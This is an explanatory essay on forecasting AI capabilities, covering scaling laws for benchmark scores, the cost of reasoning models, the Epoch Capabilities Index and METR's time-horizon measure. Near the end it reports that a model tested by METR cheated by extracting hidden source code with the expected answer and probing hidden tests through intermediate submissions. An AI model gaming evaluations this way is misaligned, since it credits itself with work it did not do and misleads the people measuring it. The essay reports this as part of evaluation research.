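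Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that attributing jumps to the scoring method does not explain how to predict which scores will rise abruptly, or when. Wei and colleagues had found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

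All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right choice. Jason Wei argued that for arithmetic, only the correct answer matters. The same is true of much paid work, since a program with one wrong line may not run. If a job takes a hundred steps and every step must succeed, 99% reliability per step gives a success rate of 37%, and 99.9% gives 90%. Smooth progress on the steps can therefore make a machine useful quite suddenly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether such an ability should count as emergent. The label matters less to a forecaster than whether the smooth progress can be measured early enough.

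### Ways of predicting a score

OpenAI used such a smooth measure to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from smaller models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. It took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged the results and fitted a power law to the average. The prediction was close. According to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem could get worse with scale even while the average improved smoothly.

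A common alternative is to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to a test, then convert that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. Meta used this method for Llama 3. Its main advantage is that this loss can improve while accuracy is still at chance, so small models provide useful data.

In 2024, Bhagia and colleagues tested the two-step method by using small models to predict the scores of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The small models together took about 1% as much compute to train as the larger ones. The predictions were within two points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

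The two-step method can go wrong at either step. The first step depends on careful work with the small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. No law was visible after trying four combinations of training settings for each model size, and getting an accurate one required 256 combinations.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan and colleagues, used the published scores of about a hundred models instead of training new ones. It found that a few underlying factors accounted for most of the variation across benchmarks. Within a family of models, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, though some families used compute more efficiently than others. Ruan and colleagues could then predict performance on a harder test, such as how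 well GPT-4 acts as an agent, from scores on simpler ones.

This method makes models from different companies comparable, but only if someone has measured the relevant abilities in existing models. Compute also seems to drive only part of what the factors describe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that three factors explained about 95% of the variation in its data, but only the largest rose clearly with pre-training compute.

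### Four studies that seem to disagree

The most pessimistic recent result comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Performance on the other 28 jumped, got worse, reversed direction, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

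Krajewski and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion by predicting accuracy directly from training compute. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict how scores change during training, so they did not have to choose a formula. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, based on the top 2% of models.

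| Study | Evidence | What it predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | 46 tasks from existing training runs | Score from loss | 18 tasks followed a simple curve |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 130 training runs, 12 benchmarks | Score with up to 6.7 times more compute | Average error of 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues | 144 training runs, 66 tasks | The last 80% of a run from the first 20% | Average error of 2.0 points, against 3.6 for curves based on loss |
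| Zhang and colleagues | About 7,000 models, 6 benchmarks | Best score in the next three months at similar compute | Stable on four benchmarks |

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers mean different things by "predictable". Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at the shape of the curve, while Krajewski, Hu and their colleagues measured the average error. A task with no trend can still have a small average error, because a forecaster only has to guess that the score will stay the same.

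Results from Hu and colleagues show that a method can have a small error and still predict little better than a simple guess. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from other training runs gave an error of 3.9 points. The usual S-shaped curve gave 3.6 points, even though the researchers supplied it with the model's actual future loss. Knowing the loss probably helped so little because most of the models were too small to do much better than chance on MMLU. The neural network cut the error to 2.0 points.

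### Tasks, data and models

The choice of tasks explains part of the conflict. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks and excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance from each fit. Their formula therefore describes how an ability improves once it has appeared. They say that reliable prediction starts only above a level of compute that differs between tasks, and many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues listed happened below such a level. Even among the twelve benchmarks, the average error ranged from 0.5 points on one set of science questions to 5.6 on grade-school maths problems.

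Training data matter at least as much. Krajewski and colleagues trained most of their models on a fixed mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. When they used only web text, the models scored at chance on coding and maths, which a developer could not have predicted from the compute budget alone. The formula still fitted the eight benchmarks on which the models scored well above chance.

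The text used to measure loss can even change which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. They tested the models on CoQA, which involves answering questions in conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models seemed to do better when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do better when they measured it on program code.

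Loss is a better guide to abilities when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. But the paper adds that those abilities can be hard to predict. Loss can therefore help a company compare versions of its own model, but it is much less useful for forecasts that cover several companies and many years of changing data.

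The same benchmark can also show different trends in different studies. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appeared in two earlier studies and found that three behaved differently between them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, so the conflict does not show that the task itself is unpredictable.

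The usual S-shaped curves also predict poorly for unfamiliar models. When Hu and colleagues applied them to model families that differed in design, size and training data, the error was about four times as large as for new runs of a familiar model. The neural network did better, but its input included the scores from the first fifth of each run.

### Whether to go through loss at all

Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than the two-step method. In their comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which the second step magnifies. Their formula is

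−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^α,

where *C* is training compute, *Q* is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores zero, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times more compute multiplies −ln *Q* by 0.6. A model with a score of 10% then improves to 25%, 44%, 61% and 74% over four tenfold increases. The gains grow at first and then shrink, which gives the S-shape common in benchmark results.

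The curve that Krajewski and colleagues fit has the same form that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain the jumps in accuracy. If loss per token falls as a power law and every token must be right, the negative logarithm of task success also falls as a power law. Krajewski and colleagues do not give this as the reason for their fit, and most of their benchmarks do not require long answers. But it suggests that accuracy can rise sharply and still follow a predictable curve, if the forecaster has data from the early part of the rise.

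Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that average loss adds little once earlier scores are available. About 90% of their improvement over the S-shaped curves came from using the history of scores with a flexible model, and the other 10% came from the losses on individual tokens. Adding only the average loss brought no benefit. However, predicting the rest of a training run that is already a fifth complete is much easier than predicting the performance of a model that nobody has begun to train.

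### When the curve moves over time

A curve that links scores to compute can also shift as methods improve. Zhang and colleagues fitted the best attainable scores for one period and compared them with the scores of models released in the next. On four benchmarks, including the harder exam set MMLU-Pro, about as many new models exceeded the limit as expected. On the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark, the limit kept rising.

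In data spanning 2022 to 2026, the estimated best score on the mathematics questions for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who had fitted a curve to the early models would have greatly overestimated the compute needed to score 94% in mathematics.

Much of the difference probably comes from training after pre-training, which these compute estimates leave out. Pre-trained models were already close to the best attainable scores on MMLU-Pro, but well below them on mathematics and following instructions. Leaked test questions could also raise scores, though Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of this when they compared newer and older models on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

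The stability on the other benchmarks is weak evidence about larger models, because the main tests covered only amounts of compute that both periods shared. Accounting for compute also improved the predictions less than one might expect. The share of new models above the predicted limit differed from the expected share by an average of 2.2 percentage points with the S-shaped curve, and by 3.6 points with a fixed limit that ignored compute.

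### Averages, single tasks and new tasks

A model's average score across many known tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI predicted scores for models trained with ten times as much compute as those he had fitted. His predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, but 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

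Averaging scores across tasks makes them easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel and jumps come at different scales. If fifty tasks each go from complete failure to complete success at a different level of compute, the average rises gradually, two points at a time. But the average doesn't show which task models will master next. If a job depends on one missing ability, a good average score could mislead readers about how soon a machine can do the job.

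Known tasks are also easier to predict than new ones. The neural network of Hu and colleagues predicted performance on 13 tasks it had not been trained on about as accurately as on the others, but it was still given each model's early scores on those tasks. In 2022, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and forecasters could not tell from accuracy alone when that would change. For abilities that nobody has yet managed to test, forecasters have no scores at all.

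Forecasting general AI combines these difficulties, since general AI requires success on nearly every intellectual task, including many without a benchmark. It may also require extrapolating much further than most of these tests did. The largest run by Krajewski and colleagues used roughly 4 × 10²² FLOP, about an eighth of GPT-3's compute, and extended their fit by less than one order of magnitude. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered three orders of magnitude, but only for one kind of short programming problem.

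Because predicting abilities from loss is uncertain, many forecasters now extend trends in measured performance instead. They use a combined score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or the length of the tasks that models can complete.

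## 2024–2025: reports of slowing gains and the turn to reasoning models

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that the next large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed smaller improvements than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that gains from scaling pre-training had levelled off. In a conference talk that December, he said that pre-training as the field knew it would end because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. He said the field would need new ideas.

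People used these reports to support three different claims: that the laws linking loss to compute had failed, that larger training runs no longer repaid their cost, and that developers were running out of text. Any of these could be true without the others. By the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, but customers may not pay enough for that improvement to cover the cost of the run. A shortage of text would stop developers from supplying the 3.2 times as much text that a run with ten times the compute should have, but it would not make the laws wrong.

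### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released the model code-named Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, an earlier general model, and with o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason before answering.

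| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so scaling had not stopped working. OpenAI did not publish the model's loss, so outsiders can't directly check whether it follows the scaling laws for loss. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests this indirectly. It fits a trend between compute and benchmark scores to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, then uses it to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain over GPT-4 from about ten times as much pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. This is weaker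 evidence for the scaling laws than it seems, because OpenAI also had two years to improve its methods, which should have lifted the model above a trend based on compute alone.

Some of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 came from mistakenly judging it as a full generation. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about a hundred times as much compute as the last. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, which is half a generation in orders of magnitude.

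The claim that larger training runs were no longer worth the money has better support. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, reports that OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output tokens. Yet o3-mini was far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Extra pre-training still improved models, but developers had found a cheaper way to do so.

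### Training a model to reason

OpenAI had introduced that method with its o1 model in September 2024, two months before the reports of a plateau. Before answering, o1 generates a long chain of thought, in which it can break a problem into steps, detect mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning but published few details.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a pre-trained model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, with a separate reward for following the required format. The training program then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

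advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 follow the format. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for the wrong ones, with limits on how far each update can move the model. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs problems the model can already solve occasionally.

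DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model took the most common of several answers. Nobody showed the model how to reason during this training, but its answers grew steadily longer and began to include checks of earlier steps. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

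Developers could now also use compute to do more reinforcement learning or to let the finished model reason for longer each time someone used it.

### How to read a logarithmic compute axis

OpenAI launched o1 with two charts of its AIME accuracy, one against the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used in answering. In both, the points rise along a fairly straight line. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes this as smooth improvement. The compute axis is logarithmic, however, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means

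score = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(compute),

where *b* is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase.

OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Toby Ord could still estimate the slopes from the spacing of the marks. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he calculates that the score rises from about 20% to 80% with a hundred times as much inference compute, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. With a hundred times as much reinforcement learning, it rises only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as steep. The slopes imply these costs, counting the compute needed for a score of 20% as 1:

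| AIME score | Inference compute | Reinforcement-learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 35% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 65% | 32 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 100 | 10,000 |

The first 15-point step on the chart takes only 2.2 extra units of inference compute and the last takes 68, although the steps look the same size. The line must also flatten eventually, because no score can exceed 100%. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the AIME. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, a gain of nine points for 64 times the compute.

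A straight line on this kind of chart is also weak evidence of good reasoning. Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that researchers got similar lines by running ordinary language models on each problem up to thousands of times and keeping the best answer. He guesses that o1 does better than this brute-force method, but OpenAI's charts can't show by how much. A real improvement would make the line steeper, raise the level at which it flattens, or at least reach the same score with less compute.

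OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of o3, its next reasoning model, shows how easy these charts are to misread. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, o3 scored 76% in a low-compute setting and 88% in a high-compute one, against 25% to 32% for o1. But o3's low-compute setting used more than ten times as much compute as o1's lowest setting, and its high-compute setting used more than a thousand times as much. OpenAI had also trained this o3 for the benchmark. Since no test compared the models at equal compute, the chart did not show how much of the jump came from a better model.

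The expensive setting cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. In April 2025, the benchmark's organisers raised their estimate for the cheaper setting from $20 to $200 a puzzle. Ord (2025) inferred that the expensive setting had probably cost $30,000 a puzzle.

### The limits of cheap reinforcement learning

Ord checked his estimate for reinforcement learning against a chart from o3's launch. AIME accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of training compute, covering both o1 and o3. His estimate implies a gain of 60 points over that range, close to the actual gain of about 62.

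He also estimated how much more compute it would take to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took a hundred times as much pre-training compute. Earlier studies suggest that the same gain requires about a thousand times as much inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so it would require a millionfold increase in training compute.

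In Ord's view, scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap only because it started so small. If o1's reinforcement learning cost 1% as much as its pre-training, using ten times as much would raise the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pre-training. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Elon Musk's xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal costs in July 2025, and Ord thought that the other leading companies were not far behind.

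Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence on slopes is thin. Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes, and better training methods can change them. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved training algorithm more than doubled the slope. If the same happened at large scale, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to a hundredfold or less. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget.

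Epoch AI's reply is a good reason to distrust the figure of 10,000, but Ord's argument about the small base does not depend on that figure. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning now takes up most of training compute, so a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training compute more than fivefold, whatever the slope.

### Who pays for longer answers

A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord therefore tried to separate the gains from each in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. He first estimated how much better the reasoning model did with answers of the same length, then how much more it gained from longer ones.

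| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long, and so about 30 times as expensive. An earlier analysis by two Epoch AI researchers attributed about half of the gain to training. They compared the old model with the new one after turning off the new model's reasoning mode, but the new model still wrote about twice as much. Ord's correction is sensible, though it covers only one pair of models.

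The extra cost may not last. In its reply, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, faster than the fourfold Ord assumed in his essay on o3. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

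At these rates, a task that costs a hundred times too much becomes affordable in two to three years. Epoch AI warns, however, that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models responsible for much of the price decline, because such models tend to be less reliable on other work. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of a given score was falling rapidly, but that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models.

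Inference costs can also rise because models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that using a leading model costs roughly 3% as much as hiring a person for the longest tasks the model can complete with a 50% success rate, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown. If so, inference costs have not yet become a separate obstacle to automation. They matter more for forecasts of widespread use than for forecasts of the first system that can do a task at any price.

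### GPT-5 and forecasts from training compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 performed better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Continuing the earlier pattern of hundredfold increases between generations would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP.

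Epoch AI explains this with rough, illustrative figures. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training, the new reasoning methods would match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time, and competitors were already ahead in coding. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because the final training run is only part of the cost.

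A forecast based only on training compute would have predicted that GPT-5 would be worse than GPT-4.5. More generally, the largest training runs were no longer a reliable guide to the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over the period.

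Forecasters can count reasoning as algorithmic progress. It gave the equivalent of a tenfold saving in pre-training compute within months, which would take about two years at the usual rate of threefold a year. But forecasters can correct their calculations of effective compute only afterwards, because researchers have to measure the saving from the performance that the forecast was meant to predict. Inference also complicates estimates of training compute like Cotra's, because the same trained model can now succeed or fail at a task depending on how long it reasons.

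Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6, because reinforcement learning would soon take up too much of the budget to expand cheaply. It also noted that training compute had become harder to define. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

### Testing the claim of a stall

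To tell whether progress slowed, forecasters need a measure that covers both older and newer models. A single benchmark is too hard for the early ones or too easy for the later ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents a score that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. The index gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness α, chosen so that

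expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

fits the known results as closely as possible. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. Models do not all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. The formula leaves the units open, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

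Epoch AI gives these scores in its data to August 2026:

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | no | 127.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | no | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | yes | 155.1 |
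| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | yes | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | yes | 162.5 |

The reports of a plateau came during one of the steepest rises in the index. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the best score again rose about 15 points a year.

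Reasoning models probably explain much of the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted the data better than the other curves tested. Since September 2024, the best score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since the estimated speed-up began five months before o1. Models without reasoning gained only 1.4 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the eleven months to GPT-4.5. The uncertainty range for GPT-4 alone is about nine points wide, so the small early gain may be partly due to measurement error.

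The index's units also limit what forecasters can conclude from it. *General capability*, a forum post criticising such measures, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. A different formula could stretch or compress the upper part of the scale, which would change the 90% figure. It is some reassurance that METR's measure, which is based on how long tasks take people, also shows faster progress in 2024 rather than a stall, though the speed-up was only 40%, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

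However, the index doesn't account for cost and covers only what benchmarks test. Ord argued in a reply to Ben West, in the 2026 thread by Tremlett and Ord, that reinforcement learning mainly improves skills that have checkable answers and that companies choose to train, so benchmarks now represent other abilities less well than they did before reasoning models. The index could therefore grow steadily even if progress is slower on work that is hard to check.

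Progress in 2025 also fell short of what some forecasters had thought possible. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had seen reasonable arguments for expecting very rapid progress that year as companies scaled up reinforcement learning. In August, after GPT-5's release, he judged that progress in 2025 had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, at least in software engineering, but without a very large jump. He took this as evidence against the earliest dates for general AI. *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* describes a stronger reaction among officials in Washington, who concluded from a botched launch that AI would not improve much more, even though GPT-5's reasoning versions were the best models of their kind.

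In February 2026, Ord expected only a little slowing that year and appreciable slowing from 2027, once companies had used up the easy gains from reinforcement learning. The index shows no slowdown up to August 2026, but that is too early to settle his forecast. METR's November 2026 finding of faster progress at Anthropic relied partly on the company's own version of the index and on unreleased models, according to the website Globaia, so outsiders can't check it.

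## 2025–2026: forecasting from the length of tasks AI can do

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed rating each model by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Unlike a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a time horizon corresponds to a particular amount of work, so a forecaster can ask when the horizon will reach a week or a month.

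### How METR measures a horizon

METR currently uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from seconds to more than a day. Each task has written instructions, and a program rather than a person scores the result.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it against the clock, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

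METR also gives the model the tools it needs and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results,

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β). At 80% success the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/β halvings.

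For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives these success rates:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

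### From four minutes to sixteen hours

METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. The table shows the 50% horizons before and after, with two later models added.

| Model | Original estimate | Revised estimate | 95% interval for the latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 min | 4 min | 2 to 7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
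| o3 (April 2025) | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | – | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (added May 2026) | – | about 16 h | unreliable |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) gives the figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

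The January revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also raised the estimated rate of recent progress, because older models now scored lower and newer ones higher. METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period from 2023 onwards, and from 109 days to 89 for the period from 2024 onwards. The estimate for the period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had reused the oldest models' original scores instead of rerunning them.

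METR thinks the new tasks represent a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks are used. In this case, changing the tasks moved it by about a fifth for the same models.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it had fitted the curves. The correction lowered its February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12.

### Running out of long tasks

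METR can estimate a model's horizon only if it has some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. By early 2026, few tasks remained that the best models consistently failed. A handful of successes or failures could move the estimate a long way, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the estimate was. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure any horizon above 16 hours.

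The human times are also least certain for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too long, the newest models' horizons are too long as well, while GPT-4's is unaffected, so progress looks faster than it was.

Cheating also made the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability,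 since it might have completed the task without cheating.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tests include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set, and others that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

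The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to a task such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. The original horizon was measured only on tasks that a program could score, so it could rise quickly even if the models remained weak at judgement.

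### Whether longer tasks are harder

METR's method for fitting its curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve whose shape was estimated from the data.

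The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people ten times as long are barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

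This affects the time estimates for the 2023 and 2024 models more than it affects the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability without converting it into time. Once rescaled, these abilities almost matched METR's published horizons, so METR's chart may be a good record of general ability on software tasks even where its time estimates are wrong. The two statisticians do not dispute the exponential growth.

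The flat stretch matters more for extrapolation. Nobody knows whether the relation stays straight for tasks that take weeks. If there is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, a modest improvement could raise a model's horizon from one week to two months. If the curve steepens there, the horizon could stall even as models improve.

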